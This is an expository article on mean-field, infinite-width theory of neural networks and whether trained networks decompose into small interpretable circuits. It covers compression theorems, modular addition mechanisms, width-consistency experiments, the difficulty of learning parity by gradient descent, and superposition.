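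For a small network with $d$ inputs and $M$ neurons per hidden layer, at most $d+M+1$ quantities per neuron need to be close to their targets: the first-layer weights, the $M$ totals and the readout weight. Keeping each quantity within a margin of $\rho$ takes about $\log(1/\rho)$ nats, plus half the square of its target value. With 100 inputs, 20 neurons and a margin of 0.001, the margins account for about $121\times6.9\approx836$ nats per neuron, regardless of the cloned network's width.

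The margin also lets the clones differ slightly from one another. The random parts of the weights turn these differences into noise, which can grow by a constant factor with each layer. Vaintrob and Hänni suppress this noise by making $\rho$ exponentially small. The resources required remain polynomial because they depend on $\rho$ only through its logarithm.

### Subsampling

The other half of the proof turns a wide network into a narrow one. In an infinitely wide version of the four-bit parity network, the first hidden layer's neurons are split equally among jobs A to D. If we keep 400 of these neurons at random, each job gets 100 on average, give or take about 9, so the total signal from the A neurons is typically wrong by about 9 per cent. Keeping 40,000 neurons, a hundred times as many, gives each job 10,000 on average, give or take about 87, which makes the error ten times smaller,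 about 0.9 per cent.

The same rule holds for any average over independent neurons. Let $q_i=a_i\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$ be neuron $i$'s contribution to the output on an input $x$. Its mean over the whole layer is the network's output $f(x)$, and its variance is $\sigma^2$. If $m$ neurons remain, the expected squared error of their average is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i-f)\Big)^2\Big]=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[(q_i-f)(q_j-f)\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

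The terms that pair two different neurons average to zero because the neurons are independent given the background. The other $m$ terms are $\sigma^2$ each, so the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt m$.

This argument is well established for networks with one hidden layer. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019) treats the choice of neurons as Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average from random samples, and bounds the squared error of approximating a function $f$ with $m$ neurons by $3\|f\|^2/m$. The norm $\|f\|$ reflects how large the weights must be to represent $f$.

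Good error bounds are harder to prove for networks with more hidden layers. In *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020), halving the error bound takes 4 times as many parameters with one hidden layer, 64 times as many with two and 1,024 times as many with three. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves a better bound for the same kind of network, in which each neuron outputs zero if its summed input is negative and otherwise outputs the sum. The new bound is a sum of $1/\sqrt m$ terms, one for each hidden layer, so the weaker bounds for deeper networks were partly due to the earlier proof.

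Vaintrob and Hänni need the small network to agree with the wide one on all $2^d$ inputs at once. They can get this because errors far above the typical size are exponentially rare. If every neuron's contribution lies between $-1$ and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above $t$ on a given input to $2e^{-mt^2/2}$. Adding up the probabilities for all the inputs gives at most

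$$2^{d+1}e^{-mt^2/2}.$$

With 100 bits and $t=0.1$, a random selection of 15,000 neurons has less than a 1 per cent chance of being inaccurate on even one of the $10^{30}$ inputs. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of inputs but only about doubles the number of neurons needed.

A neuron with a huge readout weight could break the assumption that contributions lie between $-1$ and 1. Low reduced entropy makes such neurons rare, so the proof can cap their weights and hardly change the output.

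### Active and lazy directions

Averaging works for the last hidden layer, but earlier layers pose another problem. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i W_i z_i$ from the first, and a large part of its weights is still random. Suppose the random part of this sum is 0.7 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. If only 100 neurons remain and the factor becomes $1/\sqrt{100}$, the random part might be $-1.2$. Both values are typical of the same bell curve. If the original layer is infinitely wide, keeping more neurons doesn't bring the random part closer to its original value, because the sum is divided by $\sqrt N$ rather than $N$ and so isn't an average.

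Vaintrob and Hänni handle this by dividing the layer's responses into the directions described in the previous section. They choose a cutoff $\lambda_0$ and treat directions with at least that strength as active and the rest as lazy. There are at most $1/\lambda_0$ active directions.

The small network must preserve each selected neuron's response along the active directions, because those directions carry what the network has learned. The proof sets the neuron's incoming weights according to how strongly each neuron of the previous layer expresses each active direction. This turns the active part of the sum into an ordinary average, whose error falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

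For the lazy directions, the proof draws new random weights from the prior and removes any component that would contribute to the active directions. The neuron's lazy response changes, perhaps from 0.7 to $-1.2$, but its statistics stay almost the same, and the later layers depend only on those statistics.

The proof therefore has to show that the data had barely changed the statistics of the lazy directions in the first place. Let $c$ be the average strength of the data's pull on a neuron along these directions. The neuron's response along each of them has a variance of at most $\lambda_0$ under the prior, which leaves the pull little to work with. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that replacing the lazy part changes the neuron's average output on any input by at most

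$$c\,\sqrt{\lambda_0}.$$

With $c=10$ and a cutoff of one in a million, this is 0.01. But with such a low cutoff, there may be up to a million active directions to preserve.

The bound would be useless if $c$ could be enormous, but low reduced entropy also prevents that by limiting how far the posterior can move from the prior. If the distance is $R$ nats per neuron, the mean square of any one standard weight, averaged over the neurons, is at most $4R+2\log2$. For $R=25$, the typical size is at most about 10. Low reduced entropy also means that an accurate solution needs at most a polynomially large $\bar\beta$, the factor that sets how heavily accuracy counts. A low-entropy solution therefore can't depend on a few very large weights or spread essential information so thinly over weak directions that no small selection of neurons would preserve it.

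The proof applies this step to each layer in turn, working backwards from the output. This produces a network of polynomial width that matches the infinitely wide one on every input, to within any chosen tolerance. Errors can multiply from layer to layer, so the bounds worsen quickly with depth.

### From a small network to good predictions

The existence of an accurate small network does not guarantee that a learner will find an accurate solution from limited data. The link between prior probability and data is easiest to see in a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training examples. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analysed this procedure, which is a way of sampling from a Bayesian posterior. If a random network computes the true function with probability $p$, the learner needs about

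$$\frac{\log(1/p)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples to be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. It will try about $1/p$ networks before it stops. A network that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Once $n$ is comfortably above $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$, it is unlikely that any of the bad candidates will fit them all by luck.

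This argument gives no guarantee at infinite width. In the mean-field scaling, $p$ is about $e^{-Ns_\infty}$, so the number of examples required grows in proportion to $N$. Buzaglo and colleagues prove bounds that also grow with width, but far more slowly than the number of parameters. In their two-layer case, each weight takes one of $Q$ values. A wide network computes the same function as a narrow one if it contains copies of the narrow network's neurons and every spare neuron has a readout weight of exactly zero. Each spare neuron adds $\log Q$ nats to the bound on $\log(1/p)$. With 100 inputs, 10 useful neurons and $Q=16$, the bound is about 5,500 nats at a width of 1,000 and 2.8 million at a width of a million.

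Vaintrob and Hänni avoid this problem by counting small networks instead of wide ones. They first show that the posterior fits the training data. An accurate small network exists, and cloning it shows that a random wide network is accurate with probability at least $e^{-NK}$, where $K$ is polynomial in $d$. Since the posterior weights accuracy by $N\bar\beta$, the factors of $N$ cancel, and its average training error can exceed that of these accurate networks by at most $K/\bar\beta$. With $K=50$ and $\bar\beta=5{,}000$, the excess is at most 0.01 at any width.

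Compression then supplies a small counterpart for the function the wide network has learned. The counterpart depends on the training data, but it always belongs to a class fixed in advance, namely networks of a certain polynomial width with weights below a certain size. For example, a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons has 7,550 weights, excluding biases. Choosing one of 1,000 values for each weight takes about 52,000 nats in total, regardless of how many neurons the wide network has.

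With enough training examples relative to the size of this class, every network in it has a training error close to its true error. The wide network has a low training error, so its counterpart in the class does too, and the counterpart's true error is therefore also low. Because the two networks agree on every input, the wide network must also predict new cases well. This last step requires the compression to work on all inputs, not just the training examples.

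The theorem's proof must also show that, conversely, learning implies low reduced entropy. A network of width proportional to $n$ can memorise any $n$ examples. Cloning that network shows that fitting the examples moves the posterior only polynomially many nats per neuron from the prior. If the posterior also predicts new cases well, accurate networks can't have been much rarer under the prior than networks that fit the examples, so the target's reduced entropy must be polynomial.

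### A data size that belongs to the task

The theorem suggests that every simple task has a characteristic data size, $D_0$. This is the number of random examples after which a mean-field Bayesian network of any width has learned the task to a chosen accuracy. Choosing a higher accuracy can raise $D_0$.

Vaintrob uses this idea to support the claim that circuits have effectively infinite width. If the learned function hardly changes after $D_0$ examples, the rest of the data adds almost nothing for the network to represent. The width would then have to be very large only compared with $D_0$, not with the whole training set. A layer of 4,096 neurons is tiny next to a billion examples but about 40 times as wide as a $D_0$ of 100. Vaintrob would expect the mean-field description to work for a multi-billion-parameter model trained only on a simple task, such as continuing repeated patterns, if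 the training were Bayesian and used mean-field regularization.

He also connects $D_0$ to jobs. Each training example contributes one number to the calculation of the background, so the amount of data limits how complicated the background and its jobs can be. If $D_0$ examples are enough to determine the function, then $D_0$ numbers might be enough to determine the jobs. The complexity of an explanation would then depend on the task rather than the number of parameters.

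This inference goes further than the theorem, which shows that the learned function stays accurate at infinite width but not that the distribution of neurons stops changing after $D_0$ examples. More data could leave the function unchanged while making the posterior favour one way of computing it over another. The theorem also gives only a polynomial bound on $D_0$ and does not determine how many times wider than $D_0$ a layer must be, so it does not establish whether a ratio of 40 is enough.

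The argument also applies only to simple tasks. Predicting text as a whole may have a characteristic data size $D_0$ far larger than any model's width. The argument would apply to a language model only if the model's computation split into parts that each have a small $D_0$, which is a separate claim of the conjecture.

### The limits of the result

The theorem assumes that inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, unlike real text or images. It also requires activation functions that never exceed 1 in size and don't change too steeply. The limit on size prevents a single neuron from dominating a layer's average, so it rules out a form of specialisation by assumption. Vaintrob regards the restrictions on inputs and activation functions as largely cosmetic. He points out that an unbounded activation function can be clipped at a high value, and that networks with bounded functions perform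 about as well in practice. This is a reasonable argument about activation functions, but the extension to other input distributions is still only expected.

The result also concerns the Bayesian posterior, and it is about the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to find a solution. Some related guarantees exist for gradient training. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Mean-field analysis of polynomial-width two-layer neural network beyond finite time horizon*, showed that in certain problems a network with polynomially many neurons closely follows the infinite-width dynamics throughout training. Their analysis covers networks with one hidden layer and depends on a condition relating how sharply the forces on a neuron vary to how fast that neuron is moving.

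A polynomial bound is a loose standard of simplicity. For $d = 100$ bits, $d^{10}$ is $10^{20}$ neurons, more than any computer could hold. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim practical constants, and the exponents grow with depth. They also decline to present the result as a theorem about Boolean circuits. A network of polynomial width is roughly a circuit of polynomial size, but their conversions do not preserve depth, which distinguishes many classes of circuits from one another. The theorem can separate functions that need exponentially large networks from those that don't, but it does not show that a particular circuit is small enough for a person to understand.

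The theorem also does not cover every width. It relates infinite width to polynomial width, leaving out widths that are finite but larger than any polynomial. At those widths, averages over neurons still fluctuate, and the proof would need to control the fluctuations on all $2^d$ inputs. Vaintrob and Hänni left this case and the scalings above $\gamma=1$ to a companion paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Vaintrob has said that for scalings above $\gamma=1$ the result holds at all widths above some polynomial, and that he expects the same at $\gamma=1$ but lacks one of the lemmas.

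The largest gap between the theorem and the conjecture concerns structure. The theorem covers only a single target, so it doesn't show whether a network decomposes. It also compares only the functions that networks compute, and two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. For example, a network can compute four-bit parity with the six gates of the previous section, which combine the bits in pairs, or by counting the ones with four neurons and alternating signs. Both methods are small and correct on all 16 inputs. Compression does preserve some of a network's internal structure, since it keeps the active responses of the neurons it selects. But it builds the small network from the wide network's own neurons. A small network trained separately on the same task might use the other method.

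## Whether trained networks of ordinary width follow the infinite-width description

The conjecture is about networks of ordinary width trained by gradient descent, but the infinite-width theory describes Bayesian networks that nobody could build. The theory is easiest to compare with trained networks on addition modulo a prime number, because researchers have worked out how small trained networks solve this task and the theory's equations for it are simple enough to solve.

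### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo $P$ is the arithmetic of a clock with $P$ hours, numbered from 0 to $P-1$. On a 23-hour clock, $15+12=4$. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and scores each of the $P$ possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113, and described its method in 2023. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network takes sines and cosines of both numbers at several frequencies and combines them using trigonometric identities.

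To see why this works, choose a frequency $k$ and place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/P$. Adding two numbers modulo $P$ corresponds to adding their angles, since a full turn leads back to the same point. The network can therefore score a candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is 1 if $c$ is right and less than 1 otherwise. On the 23-hour clock, the best wrong answers score 0.96, so a small error could change the outcome. More frequencies solve this problem. There are 11 distinct ones, and if the network adds up the scores for all of them, the right answer gets 11 and every wrong answer gets $-0.5$.

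To get the angle $\omega(a+b)$, the network has to multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Squaring a sum is one way to do this. Suppose that hidden neuron $i$ computes

$$\big(\cos(\omega a+\alpha_i)+\cos(\omega b+\beta_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are shifts, or phases, that differ from neuron to neuron. Multiplied out, this contains the useful term $\cos(\omega(a+b)+\alpha_i+\beta_i)$ and several others that depend on $a$ alone, $b$ alone or $a-b$. Let the neuron's readout weight for answer $c$ be $\cos(\omega c+\alpha_i+\beta_i)$. If the phases are independent and spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel in the average over many neurons, leaving $\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. No single neuron knows the answer, but the population average gives it, which is the kind of computation that a mean-field theory can describe.

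Networks trained by gradient descent learn populations like this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on the 23-hour clock. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies were represented, with an average of about 47 neurons each. Neurons with the same frequency had almost evenly spread phases and weights of nearly the same size, so they were nearly interchangeable, as expected for neurons with the same role.

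He and colleagues also explain how each neuron gets its frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Within each neuron, the frequency with the best combination of initial size and phase alignment then outgrows the others exponentially. Because the outcome depends on the neuron's own starting weights, the frequencies can end up divided among the neurons without direct coordination.

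### What the theory predicts for addition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive the distribution of a typical neuron's weights for this task. The network has one hidden layer, squares each neuron's input and has separate weights for $a$ and $b$. The derivation assumes training by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and random noise at every step. After long enough training, the weights become a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. The strength of the noise, $\sigma^2$, determines how much accuracy counts, and reducing it has a similar effect to adding data.

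The background would normally be a long list of errors, one for every sum in the addition table. Using the table's symmetries, Rubin and colleagues reduce it to a single number $r$, the fraction of the target that the network has yet to learn. Let $\Phi$ be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights for $a$, and suppose that it is equally strong in the weights for $b$. The negative log-probability of that strength is then, up to a constant,

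$$S(\Phi)=P\Big(\Phi-u\,r^2\,\Phi^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\Big),$$

where $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$. The first term is the prior's penalty on large weights. The second is the benefit of reducing the network's error. The third is an additional penalty, of strength $\gamma$, that the researchers chose because it keeps the equations solvable.

When the noise is high, $u$ is small and the most probable strength is zero. The neurons' weights then fluctuate around zero much as they would under the prior, as in the lazy limit. As the noise decreases, a second minimum of $S$ forms at large $\Phi$ and deepens. The two minima are equally deep when $ur^2=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations for 1,000 neurons and $P=401$. With their settings and $r=1$, this formula gives a transition at $\sigma^2\approx0.24$, close to the 0.227 they found numerically.

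Only some of the neurons can switch at this point, because each neuron that picks up a useful frequency reduces the error $r$, which weakens the pull on the others and raises the second minimum again. For each frequency, just enough neurons switch to keep the two minima level. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, where droplets form just fast enough to keep the pressure constant. During this mixed phase, the distribution of a neuron's weights is a mixture of bell curves, one around zero and others around the useful values. The phase lasts until the noise falls to about 0.175, by which time the remaining error is about 30 per cent smaller. Below that noise level, almost no neurons remain near zero.

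They propose that this transition explains grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to get new cases right. Before the transition, the network's kernel treats all 160,000 wave patterns that vary with both $a$ and $b$ alike, including the 400 in the target. The network therefore needs roughly the whole addition table to learn the task, so it can memorise sums but not work out new ones. After the transition, the neurons contain the cosines that the trigonometric method requires.

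Vaintrob and Greenspan claim too much for this work in the case of modular addition. They present it as a complete account of what each neuron does, confirmed by experiment to extremely high precision, and say it also predicts the fraction of the data the network needs to start generalising. But the calculation uses the complete addition table, so there are no new sums to generalise to, and it varies the noise rather than the amount of data. The paper also contains no trained networks for this task. It compares its solution with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, whose trained networks also had cosine weights, and finds the two consistent.

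The predicted neurons also differ importantly from the trained ones in how many frequencies each has. The additional penalty treats every frequency separately, so one neuron can have several. Taken literally, the equations imply that at low noise a typical neuron would have nearly all 200 frequencies, whereas each neuron that He and colleagues examined had one. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, using an approximation. The theory derives the cosines from first principles, which is a considerable success, but this version does not explain how the frequencies are distributed among the neurons.

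### A direct comparison on a simpler task

Rubin and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks on Ringel's example of a linear function plus a small cubic one, both along the same hidden direction. They trained 200 networks, each with 700 hidden neurons, on 3,000 examples with 150 input variables. They then measured how far each neuron's weights pointed along the hidden direction, which gave 140,000 measurements.

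The theory predicts a transition when a certain combination of width, data, noise and number of inputs reaches about 30.2, which for these networks corresponds to a noise level of 0.18. Above that noise level, the measurements should form a single hump around zero, and below it two more humps should appear near 1 and $-1$, made up of neurons that have aligned with the hidden direction. The trained networks showed both patterns, and they began to learn the cubic part at around the predicted noise level. But the researchers tried only the noise levels 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the experiment can place the transition only between 0.15 and 0.2.

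The experiment was repeated at several sizes, from about 90 to 1,400 neurons, with the inputs, data and noise adjusted to match. The whole distribution agreed better with the theory in larger networks. The remaining discrepancies were greatest near the transition, where finite size should matter most according to the theory. These are ordinary widths, and the comparison covers the behavior of individual neurons as well as the network's outputs. In the lazy limit, learning the cubic part would have taken about half a million examples.

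In another experiment, with just 600 examples, the researchers changed only the width. At 700 neurons the extra humps appeared, and the error on new data dropped sharply after a long plateau. At 2,800 neurons there was only the hump around zero. Widening a network with the other settings fixed is the lazy scaling, so the wider network behaved more like a lazy one. Simply making a network wider may therefore move it away from the mean-field description, even if the narrower network fitted it well.

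### Clock or pizza

Vaintrob has given two different accounts of how similar the infinite-width solution for addition is to the one that trained networks find. With Greenspan, he wrote that both solutions use the same idealised method, but that technically one uses the "clock" version and the other the "pizza" version. Later in 2026 he wrote that both use the clock mechanism.

The names come from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. A clock network multiplies the inputs' sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum, and its scores are $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. A pizza network instead takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$ on the circle. The midpoint's direction reveals the sum, but if $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides, the midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to read. The scores therefore contain an additional factor:

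$$\big|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)\big|\cdot\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had fixed attention, so it could not vary the weight it gave each input. When they isolated one frequency at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. A standard transformer seemed to use the clock formula. Between these extremes, wider networks needed stronger attention to switch from the pizza formula to the clock formula.

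This seems to count against the idea that one mechanism operates at every width. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reached a different conclusion by analysing all the neurons of one frequency together in the same trained models. In a true clock, these neurons' inputs should trace out a circle as $a$ and $b$ vary. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, the inputs instead filled a disc, as expected if the network adds the two points. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds the same approximate algorithm in both kinds of network. If these analyses are right, width changes only the details of a single mechanism.

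Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in networks with separate weights for $a$ and $b$. The neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which preserves the positions of both $a$ and $b$. They proved that the neurons' inputs form a disc when each neuron uses the same phase for $a$ and $b$, and a torus when the two phases are independent.

The network that Rubin and colleagues analysed also has separate weights for the two inputs, and in their solution the phases are independent. It should therefore form a torus. The averaging calculation for squared neurons shows what this does to the scores. With independent phases, the average is $\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, the clock's formula. With equal phases, $\alpha_i=\beta_i$, it becomes

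$$\cos^2\!\big(\omega(a-b)/2\big)\cdot\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value.

Vaintrob and Greenspan were therefore right that the two solutions differ. The infinite-width network produces clock-like scores, while transformers, which use the same representation for both inputs, are closer to the pizza solution. But the difference comes from how the networks receive their inputs, not from their width. The theory is most fairly compared with trained networks that also have separate weights for the two inputs, and according to evidence from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, such networks have the geometry the theory implies.

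One remaining difference is that the theory treats all frequencies alike, whereas Zhong and colleagues' pizza network relied mainly on three of the 29 available. No theory that treats all frequencies alike can predict which three a particular network will use.

Modular addition also needs only one hidden layer. Vaintrob has announced joint work with Sergey Alexeev on a deep task that gradient descent can learn and that is similar to XOR, the parity of two bits. He reports that narrow trained networks and the mean-field solution again use the same mechanism, in which each type of neuron takes its inputs from two types. This would be the first such agreement on a mechanism with several steps, but the work does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

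### Comparing widths on real data

Nobody can solve the mean-field equations exactly for images and text, but researchers can train the same network at several widths and see whether the results stop changing. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this using the mean-field scaling in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Width was the number of channels (the separate filters that a layer applies to the image) in the image networks, and the length of the vectors passed between layers in the transformers.

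| Dataset | Task | Training | Width at which the loss nearly stopped changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | classify small images | one pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet | classify photographs | four passes, with altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | predict missing words in Wikipedia text | one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are all within the range engineers use; the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave similar scores to the same individual images and words, and their attention patterns became nearly identical.

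For CIFAR-5m, the researchers also plotted the distribution of the neurons' summed inputs in one of the last layers. It started as a bell curve and changed shape during training, but the new shape was almost the same at every large width. The mean-field theory predicts this, since it treats neurons as independent draws from a distribution that training has changed. Networks in the lazy scaling did not show the same consistency across widths.

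On the harder tasks, ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths had the same loss early in training, but then the narrower ones fell behind, one after another. The width needed to match the infinite limit therefore grows with the length of training. A width of 4,000 was roughly enough for one pass through Wikitext-103, which has about 100 million words, but today's language models train on far more text.

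Narrow networks differ from infinitely wide ones partly through random variation, because narrow networks with different starting weights learn slightly different functions. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes this variation. But Vyas and colleagues found that an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrowness also causes a systematic error. This error was larger than the random variation on the harder tasks. In a simplified setting, Vyas and colleagues traced it to a larger share of the task lying in patterns that the narrow networks learn slowly.

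The usual finite-width corrections to an infinite-width theory predict that the extra loss shrinks like $1/N$. The measured losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed power laws very closely, but the exponents differed between the tasks and were significantly different from 1. The networks seem to approach a limit, but not at the rate the standard corrections predict.

The agreement also failed when training repeated the data. When networks made many passes over 200,000 images, the error on the training images still depended on width even for the widest networks, though the error on new images did not. With 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, averages of narrower networks sometimes outperformed averages of wider ones. This may matter less for language models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times.

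These results are good evidence that the mean-field limit is relevant to real networks, with two reservations. Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for an infinite one, so they showed that the results converge as width increases but did not check them against a calculated prediction. They also compared whole networks, while the conjecture is about individual circuits. The early agreement could mean that networks learn simple circuits first, for which the width is effectively infinite, and complicated ones later. But the experiments would also fit a single complicated computation that gradually becomes too complicated for the network's width.

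Agreement in overall statistics does not guarantee agreement in mechanisms. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count infinite-width limits among their five main reasons for expecting such a theory, but they expect it to deal mainly in coarse averages and to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Interpretability requires more detail, because two networks with the same loss, and even similar distributions of neuron inputs, could differ in a circuit that has little effect on the loss or those distributions.

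### Mean-field theory for gradient descent

Much of the theory concerns Bayesian learning, but almost everyone, including Vyas and colleagues, trains networks with gradient methods. The main reply to this objection is dynamical mean-field theory, which Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed for deep networks in 2022. It keeps the self-consistent background but lets it change over the course of training.

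Take the mean-field network with one hidden layer, and let $\Delta_\mu(t)$ be the error on training input $x_\mu$ at time $t$. With a suitable learning rate and no weight penalty, gradient descent in small steps moves every neuron according to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu(t)\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu),\qquad
\frac{dw}{dt}=\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu(t)\,a\,\varphi'(w\cdot x_\mu)\,x_\mu .$$

The other neurons appear in these equations only through the errors. The background is therefore the whole history of the errors, and a theorist can solve for it in the following way:

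1. Guess how each error changes over the course of training.
2. Draw many neurons at random and let each follow the equations independently.
3. Average their contributions at every moment and compute the resulting errors.
4. Repeat with the new errors until they match the guess.

In deeper networks, the background must also include how similar each layer's responses are for any two inputs at any two times, so it takes much more computation.

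In the earlier example with a single training input, where each neuron contributes $aw$, the training equations become $da/dt=\Delta w$ and $dw/dt=\Delta a$. They make $a$ and $w$ increasingly similar until the average of $aw$ reaches 1 and the error disappears. By then the variance of the input weights has risen from 1 to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, whereas the Bayesian network stopped at an output of 2/3 and a variance of 1.33. The hidden layer learns in both cases, and its neurons end up with correlated weights. But the numbers differ, so a theorist who wants precise predictions for a trained network has to use the dynamical version.

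The experiments of Vyas and colleagues support the dynamical theory more than the Bayesian one. The dynamical theory predicts that wide networks that start from different random weights should follow the same course throughout training, and on CIFAR-5m they did. But Vyas and colleagues held the length of training fixed as they increased the width. Engineers usually train larger models for longer, and these results do not show whether the networks would still approach the same limit in that case.

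### Few examples but too many steps

Dynamical mean-field theory describes what gradient descent does, including where gradient descent fails. The existence of this theory therefore does not mean that the theorem about Bayesian learning extends to trained networks, and parity is a counterexample.

The parity of ten unknown bits out of 100 is a simple task by the theorem's standards. A network with ten hidden neurons can compute it, and around 50 examples are enough to rule out almost all of the 17 trillion wrong choices of ten bits.

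Gradient descent sees almost nothing of it. The gradient for a given weight depends on the target only through an average over inputs,

$$\mathbb E_x\big[y(x)\,g(x)\big],$$

where $y(x)$ is the right answer, written as $1$ or $-1$, and $g(x)$ is how strongly the output responds to that weight. The parities for different choices of ten bits are orthogonal to one another, so the squares of these averages, added up over all 17 trillion possible targets, cannot exceed the mean square of $g$. For a typical target, the average is therefore at most about one four-millionth of the size of $g$. The random variation in a gradient estimated from $n$ examples is around $1/\sqrt n$ of the size of $g$. A single step would need more than ten trillion examples before the useful signal stood out.

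A larger network does not avoid this difficulty, because the same limit applies to each of its weights. With added noise, as in Langevin dynamics, the network would eventually reach the Bayesian posterior, but this would take impractically long. The difficulty is specific to methods that improve a solution gradually. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 that constrains which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations almost instantly with little more than 100 examples.

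Other functions give gradient descent a path to follow. Vaintrob and Greenspan mention "ladder polynomials", which gradient descent can learn even though the lazy limit needs an exponential amount of data. A simple case, with bits written as $1$ or $-1$, is

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The first term immediately pulls every neuron towards $x_1$. Once some neurons respond to $x_1$, the second term pulls them towards $x_2$, and the third then pulls them towards $x_3$. If the target were only the last term, the network would have no earlier terms to learn first. The network can also learn modular addition, because every neuron begins with a small amount of each frequency, which can grow by itself.

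The Bayesian theory can therefore predict a parity circuit in a network where gradient descent would never produce one, so it is an unreliable guide to which circuits a trained network contains. Parity shows that training can fail to find a simple circuit. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which requires that the circuits training does find are simple.

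## Whether one network is many small circuits

The conjecture says that a large network consists of many small circuits. Matching the infinite-width theory does not establish this, because a network could match it and still be one large, indivisible computation. The conjecture also requires that one set of weights can hold a great many circuits without them disrupting one another, and that training produces such networks. Explicit constructions show that the first condition can be met. Evidence about the second comes from experiments that take trained networks apart, and it is much less settled.

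### More features than neurons

The simplest way to fit many circuits into a network is to give each its own neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons then has room for 1,000 circuits of ten neurons each. Superposition makes room for more. A layer of $N$ neurons has only $N$ perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and each of these can represent a feature, though the features interfere somewhat with one another.

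In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks that compress their inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and a layer of two neurons, such a network can represent the features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is active, it produces a reading of 1 in its own direction, about 0.31 in the two neighbouring directions and $-0.81$ in the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only the active feature's reading stays above zero.

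This can fail when two features are active together. If the corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order and features 1 and 3 are active, each cancels most of the other's signal, so both readings are zero after the subtraction. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets a reading of 0.31 although it is inactive. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input.

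### Computing in superposition

A circuit has to compute with its features as well as store them. Hänni and colleagues studied a layer that must output the logical AND of every pair of its inputs. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair by adding the two inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. With one neuron per pair, a layer with 1,000 inputs needs 499,500 neurons.

In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random selection of the inputs, adds them up, subtracts 1 and again replaces a negative result with zero. To check whether two particular inputs are both on, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both. Suppose 10,000 neurons each read any given input with a probability of 10 per cent, and three of the 1,000 inputs are on. About 100 neurons read any given pair. If both inputs of the pair are on, the average is around 1.1. If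 only one is on, it is around 0.2, and if neither is on, it is around 0.03. The network can easily tell the first case from the others, so 10,000 neurons can replace the almost half a million needed to give each pair its own neuron.

Hänni and colleagues' guarantees are for very large networks. One of their proofs uses a width proportional to $\log^8 m$ for $m$ inputs. That factor grows more slowly than any power of $m$, but for 1,000 inputs it is already over five million, ten times the number of pairs of inputs. The example suggests that the construction can work at much smaller sizes, but the theorem doesn't establish how small.

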